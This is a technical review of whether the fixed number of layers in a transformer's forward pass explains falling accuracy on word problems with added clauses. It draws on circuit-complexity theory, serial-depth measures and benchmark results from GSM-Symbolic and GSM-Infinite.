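# Limits on multi-step computation within one forward pass as word problems gain clauses

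## What a forward pass can compute and what a clause adds to a problem

Large language models answer grade-school word problems less reliably as the problems gain clauses, meaning statements that add a condition or a quantity. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) documented this decline in *GSM-Symbolic*, using a benchmark of the same name. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and replaced the names and numbers with variables. They then made versions with one clause removed (M1), one added (P1) and two added (P2). Average accuracy fell with each added clause from M1 to P2.

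One explanation for the decline is the models' design. Nearly all of them are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers, each of which can build only on the layers before it. If a problem needs a long chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, the model may run out of layers before it finishes, unless it writes down its intermediate results and starts again from them. It is much less clear that this limit explains the decline, because Mirzadeh and colleagues let the models write out their steps.

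### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text, usually a word or part of one. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) describes a layer as two parts in sequence. The attention part mixes some information from the vectors at earlier positions into the vector at each position, so the vector for "minute" in "$0.5 per minute" can include information about the 0.5. The feedforward part then transforms each vector separately. The layer outputs as many vectors as it received, and these are the input to the next layer.

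After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks a token. Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass and yields one output token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

Developers fix the number of layers when they design a model. In *Computational depth is all you need*, Vegesna and Dahal (2026) estimate that the leading models have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier.

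Information moves through this stack only from lower layers to higher ones. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that, at a given layer, the vector for one position can draw on earlier positions only as they stood in lower layers. The higher-layer vectors for those earlier positions may already be in memory, but a lower layer has no connection to them. The restriction exists because it allows training to process all positions of a text at once rather than one after another.

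Suppose a model has to work out how long the last stretch of a phone call lasted and then multiply by a price per minute. It finishes the subtraction, 60 − 25 = 35, in layer 60 of 100 (the layer numbers are invented), but the weights that carry out the multiplication are in layers 30 to 40, which have already run. The model can finish the calculation in that pass only if later layers can also multiply. A longer prompt would not help, because the extra positions let the model do more calculations in parallel but do not lengthen the path from input to output.

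Fan and colleagues showed the effect on a toy task in which a model reads 100 simple program statements and must track their variables. Each time a statement changes a variable, the new value sits one layer higher than the old one, until no layers are left. With three variables, an ordinary four-layer transformer scored 33.7%, while a modified version in which every layer could use the results of all layers at earlier positions scored 99.1%. An ordinary model with eight layers scored only 47.4%, and with five variables it did worse than the four-layer one. Eight layers are still very few for 100 statements, so this result is weak evidence about what extra layers do when the chain is short enough to fit within them.

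The model can avoid this restriction by writing a token. Once it has written "35", the next forward pass takes that token as input to the first layer, and all 100 layers can work on it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, note that in a standard transformer this is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones. The channel is narrow, since one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries fewer than 17 bits, while the vector used to choose it contains thousands of numbers. This seldom matters for school arithmetic, where most intermediate results are small numbers that fit in one or a few tokens.

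A chain of thought, or CoT, is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer and can read back. In the no-CoT condition, the model must answer at once. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) made an early case for written steps, arguing that a model with a fixed number of layers cannot do more computation on a harder problem before it has to answer. In its experiments, models wrote their working on a "scratchpad". On evaluating polynomials, a model with 137 billion parameters went from 8.8% to 20.1% after seeing four worked examples, and a smaller model trained on the task went from 31.8% to 50.7%. Despite these large gains, about half the answers or more were still wrong, so depth cannot have been the only difficulty.

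### How deep is one pass?

Counting layers gives only a rough measure of depth. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that nobody has settled what counts as a layer, and they count instead the elementary operations on the longest path through the network. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refine the measure and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

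depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the vectors, S is the number of tokens in the input, and the brackets mean rounding up. With vectors of 4,096 numbers and an input of 1,024 tokens, each layer contributes 75 elementary operations in sequence. Most of these add up long lists of numbers by summing pairs, then pairs of those sums, and so on, so the vector length enters only as a logarithm. The number of layers that a trained model needs for 60 − 25 depends on how training has arranged the work, so it can be found only by experiment, not from this formula.

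Some recent models loop through the same layers more than once, which can increase their effective depth without adding weights. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, describes two: Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice for an effective depth of 44, and Ouro, which runs 48 layers four times for 192. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that OpenAI uses looping in part of its Astra model. Raschka thinks this is likely but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it, and quotes the company's chief scientist as putting Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Looping raises the limit on multi-step computation in a single pass, but a limit remains as long as the number of loops is capped.

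### Clauses, operations and serial depth

*GSM-Symbolic* shows one question in several versions. In the basic version, a call from a phone booth costs $0.6 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.5 a minute after that, and the task is to find the price of a 60-minute call. The P1 version adds a further drop to $0.3 a minute, 25 minutes into the call. The P2 version keeps that drop and adds a 25% discount on bills over $10.

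The basic version takes four operations, if each operation combines two numbers. Ten minutes at $0.6 a minute cost $6, the remaining 60 − 10 = 50 minutes at $0.5 a minute cost $25, and the total is $31. A machine with enough parallel capacity could compute the $6 and the 50 minutes at the same time, because both come straight from the question. The longest chain in which each operation depends on the previous result is subtraction, multiplication, then addition, so the serial depth is three.

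In P1 the call has three stretches. The first still costs $6, the next 25 − 10 = 15 minutes cost $7.50, and the last 60 − 25 = 35 minutes cost $10.50. Two additions give the total of $24, for seven operations in all. The depth is only four, because the cost of the new stretch can be computed in parallel with the others until the final addition.

The shortest route for P2 takes eight operations at a depth of five. It multiplies the $24 by 0.75 to get $18, assuming that the discount applies. A solver that checks this must also compare $24 with $10 and then choose between the full and the reduced price. The comparison can happen alongside the multiplication because both need only the $24, but the choice must come after both.

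| Version | Answer | Operation count | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $31 | 4 | 3 |
| P1 | $24 | 7 | 4 |
| P2, discount taken as given | $18 | 8 | 5 |
| P2, with the $10 condition checked | $18 | 10 | 6 |

The clause about the third price adds three operations and one link to the chain. The clause about the discount adds one operation and one link, or three operations and two links if the solver checks the condition. A clause can also add nothing. In another problem from the benchmark, someone picks kiwis over three days, and the detail that five of them were smaller than average doesn't change the total.

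The number of clauses is therefore a poor measure of both depth and the number of operations. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in a footnote that one clause need not correspond to one reasoning step. Yet they also argue that accuracy seems to fall faster than the number of steps rises, assuming that the steps rise linearly. In the phone problem, the number of steps goes from 4 to 7 to 8, which is not linear. The argument would need the step counts for all 100 templates to be convincing.

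Computer scientists make the same distinction by drawing a calculation as a graph, with a node for each number and arrows from each operation's inputs to its output. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) defines a problem's reasoning depth, called serial depth here, as the length of the longest path through this graph, and its average parallelism as the number of nodes divided by that depth. If the numbers given in the question also count as nodes, average parallelism in the phone problem rises from about 2.7 in the basic version to 3.3 in P1, then falls to 3.0 in P2 with the discount taken as given. The third price mostly widens the graph, while the discount lengthens its longest path.

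All these figures depend on the method of solution as well as on the problem. For example, multiplying out the brackets in P1 raises the number of operations from seven to nine but leaves the depth at four.

Operation count and depth matter to a transformer in different ways. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) proves that a model that writes its steps can evaluate a graph node by node, in a number of steps proportional to the graph's size. It also proves that a looped model can evaluate the graph in a number of loops proportional to the graph's depth, because each loop handles a whole level at once. The looped model must be large enough to hold all the parallel results. The proofs establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

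### The depth hypothesis and its predictions

The depth hypothesis is that accuracy falls steeply because a problem's serial depth exceeds what one forward pass can compute. Similar views are common among researchers. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of how models carry out multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call layer depth the primary bottleneck for reasoning that a model does not write out.

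If one operation takes c layers and the model has L, a single pass can chain roughly L/c operations, less whatever the model uses to read the question and produce the answer. At ten layers per operation, a 100-layer model would have enough layers for P2 but not for a chain of a dozen steps. The value of c is unknown and probably varies between operations. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 managed seven latent steps (results computed inside the network and never written out) on a path-finding task, which may mean that each step takes many layers or that training leaves much of the depth unused.

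If the hypothesis is right, accuracy without CoT should fall more with serial depth than with operation count. Adding eight prices takes seven additions, but a model can add the prices in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, for a depth of three. A chain that alternately multiplies and subtracts can also have seven operations, but its depth is seven because each operation after the first needs the previous result. A model answering without CoT should do much worse on the chain. Accuracy should also fall abruptly, staying good up to some depth and becoming poor soon after it.

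With CoT, accuracy should stay nearly flat as clauses are added. A model that writes one operation at a time needs more steps for P2 than for the basic version, but no single step requires a deeper calculation. Ordinary errors may still add up over the extra steps, but that is a separate cause from the limit on computation within one forward pass.

Extra layers should let a model handle deeper problems before its accuracy drops, mainly when it cannot write out intermediate steps. Looped models test this more cleanly than larger models do, because they add depth without adding weights, and a model with more weights may do better for many other reasons.

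In any test without written steps, a model may get the right answer without computing the chain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the size of the circuits in their definition because a large enough table of answers could otherwise replace any calculation. Trained models have no complete table, but they may well have seen many similar problems, and they can use a familiar pattern to produce an answer that they have too few layers to derive. Success on a deep problem is therefore weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it appears, unless the model could not have guessed the answer.

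A weaker version of the hypothesis still applies when models write their steps. Every written token still comes from a single forward pass, and on the measure that Sheffield and colleagues propose, a long written answer has no more hidden depth between tokens than a single pass has. Within that pass, the model must choose what to compute next and find the right numbers for it, which can be harder than the arithmetic. In the basic phone problem, the $0.5 price applies to every minute after the tenth. In P1, a later clause limits that price to 15 minutes, and the model must account for this to write "25 − 10" instead of "60 − 10". Both calculations are a single subtraction, but choosing the right one in P1 requires using one more clause.

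A model may also skip steps. If it immediately writes that the first 25 minutes cost $13.50, it has done four operations, at a depth of three, in the pass that produces the first digits. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) treats this as a general possibility, where a written chain leaves a gap that only further serial work can fill. It also proves that no training can enable a model to complete a long serial task in a handful of written tokens, so training a model to write less does not remove the problem.

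The weaker version predicts instead that errors will cluster at lines where the model has combined several dependent operations, or where the next operation depends on several clauses at once. These errors should become rarer when the model writes smaller steps, and the length of the chain should not matter much by itself. Testing this requires finding the first wrong line in the written solutions, because accuracy on final answers doesn't show where errors occur.

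## What theory says about fixed depth and chained operations

Theorists study what a single forward pass can compute by comparing transformers with circuits. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that computes output bits from input bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists use a family of circuits for each problem, with one circuit for each input length n, and ask how fast the size and depth must grow with n.

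### TC0 and NC1

The class NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n, where n is the number of inputs, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n. Going from 1,000 inputs to 2,000 adds only a few levels. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve at a constant depth, however long the input gets, with the same limit on the number of gates. Its gates are more powerful because they take any number of inputs and check whether at least (or at most) k of them are 1. For example, a gate that tests for at most three ones outputs 0 when given 110011, which has four.

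A tree of small gates with logarithmic depth can replace one of these large gates, so every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most theorists believe that NC1 contains problems outside TC0, but nobody has proved it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if the precision of its internal numbers, in bits, is proportional to log n, where n is the input length. That is enough to store a position in the text, but not the whole text. Roughly, attention adds up contributions from many positions at once, which threshold gates can do at constant depth, and the feedforward part treats each position separately. Each layer therefore adds a constant amount of circuit depth, and since the number of layers does not grow with the input, the total depth is constant too. They suggest that any design as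 easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

Real models use 16 or 32 bits per number, regardless of input length. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that transformers with such fixed precision stay within AC0, a tighter limit than TC0. AC0 is like TC0 but without threshold gates, and its circuits cannot determine whether most of the bits in a long string are ones.

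These results concern inputs that grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when the input is short.

### Long formulas and written steps

A formula is an expression in which each intermediate result is used in only one later operation, such as 10 × 0.6 + (60 − 10) × 0.5 for the basic phone problem. Evaluating formulas of true and false values is one of the hardest problems in NC1. If constant-depth threshold circuits could evaluate such formulas of every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

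Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, extended this to arithmetic. To keep every number within one token, they worked modulo a prime p, so results wrap around as on a clock. They proved that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot evaluate all such expressions directly, even if its width grows as a power of the input length. For any number of layers, there is a length at which the transformer fails on some expression, but the theorem does not specify that length.

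Feng and colleagues also proved that a transformer with five layers and a constant width can evaluate expressions of any length if it writes its steps. At each step it performs one operation and copies the rest of the expression. Because the written tokens are fed back in as input, the effective depth of the computation grows with the length of the solution. In their experiments on four tasks, models trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%, while models trained on written steps learned the full solutions and handled longer inputs than those seen in training.

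Li and colleagues show that a constant-depth transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can compute. If the number of steps is proportional only to log n, the model stays within AC0, as it would without them.

A model with a fixed number of layers can therefore, in principle, do the arithmetic in GSM-Symbolic if it writes the steps out line by line. But Feng and colleagues start from a finished expression, while a model that reads a word problem has to work out the expression first. A decline with added clauses could come from that part of the task, which the theorem doesn't cover.

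### Shortening a chain

A chain of operations can often be computed in fewer rounds than it has operations, even when each operation needs the previous result. Take the eight operations "double, add 3, multiply by 4, add 5, triple, add 1, double, add 7", applied to a starting number x. The first four turn x into 8x + 17. The last four turn any number y into 6y + 9, and a machine can work out this second rule at the same time as the first, before it knows y. Combining the two rules gives 48x + 111.

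If each multiplication or addition counts as one level, combining two such rules takes two levels. The eight operations make four rules, which take two rounds to combine, or four levels. Applying the final rule to x takes another two levels, so the total depth is six instead of eight. With 128 operations of the same kind, the depth falls from 128 to 14. The reduction is small for chains as short as those in school problems and large for long ones. It also requires extra work, because the machine has to calculate rules as well as values.

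Chains of lookups can be shortened more neatly. Suppose each of nine boxes contains the number of another box, and the task is to start at box 1 and follow the numbers for eight hops. Following them one at a time leads to boxes 4, 7, 2, 9, 5, 3, 8 and 6. Pointer doubling needs only three rounds. The first round looks up, for every box, the number in the box it points to, which gives a table of where two hops lead. The second round applies the two-hop table to itself to get four hops, and the third applies the four-hop table to itself to get eight.

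| Starting box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 hop (given) | 4 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| After 2 hops | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| After 4 hops | 9 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| After 8 hops | 6 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The entry for box 1 in the last row is correctly 6. The method makes 27 lookups, compared with eight for the direct route, but it makes them nine at a time. This suits a transformer because attention performs a lookup at every position in each layer.

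Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that transformers can exploit this. In their task, one hop means finding the last earlier occurrence of the current letter and moving to the letter that followed it. In the string "baebcabebdea", one hop from the final "a" leads to "b" and a second leads to "c". They constructed a transformer that follows k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (rounding the logarithm down), so eight hops take five layers. Assuming a widely held conjecture about parallel computing, they also proved that about log k layers are necessary unless the model is very wide.

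Sanford and colleagues found that small models learned the same shortcut when trained on up to 16 hops. Models with four, five and six layers did well up to 4, 8 and 16 hops respectively, and their attention patterns resembled the construction in the proof. Writing out the steps is less efficient for this task, since a one-layer transformer that does so needs at least k tokens for k hops, unless it is very wide.

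Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, asked what transformers can do if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. One of their problems is to keep track of a state, from a fixed list of possible states, while reading a string of n symbols that each change it. They proved that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough. By that formula, a model with 32 layers can handle 64 symbols and a model with 80 layers about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives somewhat higher figures, 107 and 440,000, which leave out the rounding.)

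A similar theorem covers whether a path joins two points in a network. 32 layers are enough for 128 points, but the shortcut also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, where n is the number of points, or about two million tokens here.

The experiments in the 2025 paper are closer to the question of how many steps a model can chain. The models read a sequence of reorderings of five objects and had to give the combined reordering after each one. Merrill and Sabharwal trained them on 100 million sequences and recorded the longest sequence on which accuracy was still at least 95%. Among models of equal width with 6 to 24 layers, the best results fitted this line closely:

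layers ≈ 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8

On the line, the limit is about 23 reorderings for six layers and about 310 for 24 layers. Width helped much less. At six layers, the fit for width implies that making the vectors eight times longer, from 128 numbers to 1,024, raised the limit only from about 9 reorderings to 30.

So a small network can learn to chain 23 dependent steps in six layers. However, these models were trained only on this task, and they saw far more examples of it than a language model probably sees of any one kind of calculation done without writing out the steps.

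### A bound that needs no conjecture

The results on TC0 imply that a problem is out of reach only if unproved conjectures are true. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit without any. Their task is to apply L functions in sequence, where the prompt lists each function as a table. Each function takes the previous result and, in most steps, an extra number from a query. They proved that a transformer with L layers that reads from left to right, as language models do, fails at this task whenever

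H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

Here H is the number of attention heads in a layer, d is the length of the vectors each head handles, p is the number of bits per number, and n is the length of the prompt. With one more layer, a very small transformer can do the task. A one-layer transformer can also do it if it writes out L steps.

Pointer doubling fails here because the query comes last in the prompt, and positions in the tables cannot attend to anything after them. A model would have to combine the functions for every possible query in advance, which is too much to store. A transformer whose positions can also attend to later ones needs only about log L layers. Word problems can have a mild form of the same difficulty. If the length of a phone call appears only in the final question, the model cannot start on the subtractions while it processes the prices.

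The exponent on n is so small that the bound does not apply to any practical model. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, solved the inequality for the shortest prompt at which it applies. For Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, H × d × p is 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344, so the prompt must have at least 57,344^(2^112) tokens, or about 10^(10^34.4). Even a single layer of the same width would require about 10^76 tokens, while grade-school problems have a few hundred at most.

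Kurtulush accordingly treats the bound as motivation for an experiment with and without written steps, not as a prediction of its results. For short chains, the positive half of the theorem is more informative. L + 1 layers are enough for L functions, so a 28-layer model has enough layers to apply 27 functions in sequence without any shortcut.

### The label "P-complete"

Kurtulush links benchmarks to theory by assigning each one a complexity class, and describes the assignment as heuristic. Kurtulush labels GSM8K and MATH, a collection of harder mathematics problems, "P-complete". P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input length n. P-complete problems are those in P that seem hardest to speed up by working in parallel. If circuits of reasonable size, with a depth of about log n or a fixed power of log n, could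 solve one of them, such circuits could solve every problem in P, which most theorists doubt.

Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of the input. Assigning one to a fixed set of short grade-school problems is uninformative, because a constant-depth circuit could store all the answers. A complexity class could only meaningfully describe an imagined extension of the benchmark with problems of any length.

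Kurtulush's reason is that these problems chain k arithmetic operations, each depending on the previous one. But if each operation combines the previous result with a number from the question, the whole chain is a formula. The P1 version of the phone problem is also a formula: 10 × 0.6 + (25 − 10) × 0.5 + (60 − 25) × 0.3. Evaluating formulas is in NC1, at least when the numbers stay within a fixed size. The shortcut for alternating multiplications and additions shows why logarithmic depth can be enough.

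Merrill and Sabharwal list evaluating circuits, as opposed to formulas, among the P-complete problems. In a circuit, any number of later gates can use the same intermediate result. Some word problems also reuse results this way. In P2, a solver that checks the $10 condition uses the $24 for the comparison, the multiplication and the final choice. A family of ever longer problems with many such conditions and much reuse could be P-complete. With about ten operations, though, a solver can turn the circuit into a formula by recalculating shared results, with little extra computation.

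If long word problems were P-complete, there would probably be no general way to shorten their chains of operations much, and the number of layers needed to solve them in a single forward pass would grow steeply with length. If most of them are formulas, the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length.

### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth, the 2026 measure that counts elementary operations instead of layers, can quantify the depth of a particular model, which theorems about growing inputs do not. It covers only the computation between one readable output, such as a written token, and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models. The bound is 4,490 elementary operations for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model, so it is only 2.6 times as high for a model with 27 times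 as many parameters.

Sheffield and colleagues, who count slightly differently, found no openly available model with ordinary written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000. They would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has grown slowly over recent years because developers have mostly lengthened computations by letting models write more.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives a higher figure, 21,235, for the Gemma 4 26B A4B model with an input of 256,000 tokens. The higher figure need not contradict the ceiling of 17,000, because it comes from an automatic calculator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that such a calculator overshot their hand calculations by about 28%, mainly because it misses ways to merge operations.

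The result also depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma writes by revising many tokens at once over repeated passes. Its depth is 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model if people can read what each revision passes to the next, and 28.6 times if they cannot. Some depth is also of little use for reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to long sequences of very small calculations, and call this a flaw in their definition.

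In these units, adding or multiplying two numbers counts as a single operation, so the P2 problem with its condition checked has a depth of about six. Even the smallest Gemma 3 model has a bound roughly 750 times higher. The model would not necessarily be able to chain thousands of sums, because the long additions inside each layer use most of the depth, whatever the problem is. This measure can be used to show that a calculation is too deep for one pass of Gemma 3, for example if no reasonably sized circuit can do it in fewer than 20,000 levels, but not to determine whether the model's limit on arithmetic is 6 operations or 60.

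### Problems of three to ten steps

For chains as short as those in school problems, the proofs that certain transformers exist are more useful than the impossibility results. They give a number of layers that is enough for each task:

| Task | Source | Layers for 3 steps | Layers for 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following hops through a string | Sanford and colleagues | 3 | 5 |
| Applying functions listed in the prompt | Chen and colleagues | 4 | 11 |
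| Tracking a state through changes | Merrill and Sabharwal | 13 | 21 |

All these numbers are well below the layer counts of large models. No theorem here rules out a model with dozens of layers solving a ten-step problem in one pass, and a proof that did would have to involve much harder steps.

But the constructions make each step easy. The input has a clean format, every step is a lookup or something similar, and the weights serve only one task. A language model has to process ordinary sentences and do decimal arithmetic with weights that it also uses for all its other tasks. The theorems don't establish how many layers one such operation takes. For short chains, that number matters more than whether the required depth grows linearly or logarithmically with chain length.

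The shortcuts change what the depth hypothesis should predict for answers given without written steps. Each added block of layers lets a model that works through a chain in order handle a fixed number of extra steps, whereas a model that has learned to combine steps in pairs can handle chains twice as long with only a few more layers. A model that combines steps might therefore stay accurate on chains much longer than a model of the same depth could work through in order. Its accuracy would also depend on the kind of chain, since lookups and additions are easier to combine than conditional operations, where the next operation depends on the last result.

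## How accuracy falls with added clauses when models write out their steps

In theory, writing out steps lets even a shallow transformer do arithmetic of any length, but many models that do this still become less accurate as word problems get longer. On one benchmark from early 2025, a small open model fell below 50% accuracy at six operations. A reasoning model, which has learned to write a long chain of thought before it answers, stayed above 50% until 100 operations.

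### How GSM-Symbolic works

Mirzadeh and colleagues took their 100 questions from the GSM8K test set. Each template specifies which names and numbers can vary, the range for each number, and the conditions that keep the problem sensible, most often that the answer is a whole number. Software filled in every template 50 times, producing 50 sets of 100 questions for each version of the benchmark. The researchers read ten questions per template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

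The 2024 study tested 25 models: 21 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four models from OpenAI. Every model wrote out its steps on every question. The prompt told the model to solve the problem step by step, showed it eight GSM8K questions with worked solutions, and ended with "Let's think step by step." The model could write until it finished or reached the length limit. The software always picked the most probable token (greedy decoding), except with OpenAI's two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, whose interface did not offer this setting.

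None of the scores therefore measures how well a model solves these problems in a single forward pass.

### Scores from M1 to P2

The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for eight of the models.

| Model | M1 | Base set | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 79.5 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 84.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 |
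| Gemma2-27b-it | 90.2 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| o1-mini | 94.9 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 |
| o1-preview | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |

For most of these models, accuracy falls more with the second added clause than with the first. Gemma2-9b-it loses 11 points at P1 and another 26 at P2. GPT-4o-mini is an exception, losing about 11 points and then about 9. Scores also vary more between question sets as clauses are added. For Phi-3.5-mini, the spread across the 50 sets nearly doubles, from ±3.4 points on the base questions to ±6.3 on P2.

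The strongest models lose little accuracy as clauses are added. GPT-4o loses one point at P1 and about six more at P2, while o1-preview scores slightly higher on P2 than on the base set. The differences between o1-preview's four scores are not much larger than its variation from one set of questions to another.

All eight models are instruction-tuned, meaning that developers trained them further to follow instructions. Several of the published rows for models without this training look wrong. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version both have a score of 25.6% on the base set, although they scored 53.8% and 29.3% on GSM8K. Llama3-8b is listed as rising from 61% on the 100 original questions to 74.6% on the base set, exactly the score of its instruction-tuned version. The instruction-tuned results probably ended up in both rows. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance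 of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the two versions separately and found that the scores of Gemma2-9b and Llama3-8b changed significantly between the original questions and the base set, but those of their instruction-tuned versions did not.

### Pattern matching as an explanation

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that a model matches each problem to similar ones from its training and reproduces the steps of their solutions. Good matches are harder to find for longer problems, which would explain both the lower average accuracy and the wider spread. They also cite the accelerating decline, but this is weak evidence when clauses add different numbers of steps. They mention the theoretical limits of transformers but do not attribute the decline to depth, and they note that extra memory such as a scratchpad can ease those limits.

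They also tested whether practice on P1 helps with P2. Replacing the eight worked examples in the prompt with examples from P1 did not improve scores on P2. They then trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 P1 problems, generated from 50 templates that were not in the test. Its accuracy rose slightly on P1 and fell on P2.

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that more training data is unlikely to improve reasoning, but one small model and 50 templates are limited evidence for such a broad claim. The training may have made Phi-3.5 better only at problems with exactly one extra clause. The result is weak evidence against the idea that Phi-3.5 fails on P2 because it packs too many operations into one line, since thousands of worked solutions should have taught it to take smaller steps, provided the solutions themselves used small steps.

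The researchers extracted the equations from Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and tested whether the two sides were equal. On the base set 98.3% of the equations were correct, and on P2 97.1%, although the model got only 41.8% of the P2 answers right. If errors are independent, an error rate of 2.9% per equation would spoil about a quarter of solutions with ten equations, which would account for less than half of the failures on P2. In most of the other failures, the model must have written an arithmetically correct equation that did not fit the problem, or left out one that it needed.

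Gemma2-9b-it could do most of the calculations it wrote down within its forward passes. Its main difficulty was selecting which calculations to do, and that selection could still involve multi-step computation within a single pass.

### Problems with a chosen number of operations

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-∞* (also known as GSM-Infinite), controlled the number of operations with a program that generates problems of any length. They estimated that most GSM8K test problems take three or four operations and that only 26 of the roughly 1,300 take exactly eight, too few to measure accuracy at that length.

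The program draws a random graph of dependent quantities, picks one of them as the question, and counts the operations that the shortest solution needs. It then turns the graph into sentences about animals in zoos, teachers in schools or awards at film festivals. It leaves some relations for the reader to infer. For example, it may give a woman's earnings as 20 dollars in the morning and 25 in the afternoon without stating that her earnings for the day are the sum. The hard set also has implied multiplications and divisions, such as hours worked times hourly pay.

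The models could write out their reasoning here too. The table gives results on the hard set for seven of the 18 models, all from 2024 or early 2025.

| Model | Operations at which accuracy first fell below 50% | Below 10% | Average accuracy up to 30 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 17 | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15 | 30 | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 30 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 55 | 67% |
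| o1-mini | 50 | 90 | 84% |
| o3-mini | 70 | 110 | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | over 130 | 94% |

For most models, accuracy stayed near 100% on short problems, fell more and more steeply as problems got longer, then levelled off near zero. An S-shaped curve of this kind, called a sigmoid, accounted for more than 98% of the variation in accuracy (R² above 0.98) on one type of problem for three very different models: o1-mini, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-7B.

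This curve resembles the abrupt drop that the depth hypothesis predicts for answers without written steps. The larger models also stay above 50% accuracy for more operations, which could be explained equally well by their additional layers or by their having about nine times as many parameters. Llama-3.1-70B has 2.5 times as many layers as Llama-3.1-8B (80 versus 32) and stays above 50% for 2.5 times as many operations. Qwen2.5-7B, with 28 layers, falls below 50% at 7 operations, while Qwen2.5-72B, with 80 layers, does so at 21.

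The two DeepSeek models are a better comparison because the company trained both from the same 61-layer base model. R1 also learned, through reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. Its accuracy fell below 50% at 100 operations, while V3's fell below 50% at 24. The number of layers therefore cannot explain why V3 failed so much earlier.

Several other results from Zhou and colleagues are evidence against a fixed limit on depth. In their reverse problems, the text gives a total and the solver has to work back to one of its parts. On the medium set, which has no implied multiplication or division, 17 of the 18 models did worse on reverse problems than on forward ones, even though the benchmark matches the two types by operation count. Accuracy seems to depend on working out which operation to perform as well as on how many there are.

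Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B also did better when they could try each problem several times. Their overall scores rose by about the same amount each time the number of attempts doubled, with most of the gain on shorter problems. A model with too few layers for a problem should fail on every attempt, apart from lucky guesses.

Accuracy can also drop abruptly because models reach the provider's output limit, often about 4,000 tokens, on problems they might have solved with a higher limit. Zhou and colleagues had to redesign their easiest problem set because some models wrote such long solutions that this happened.

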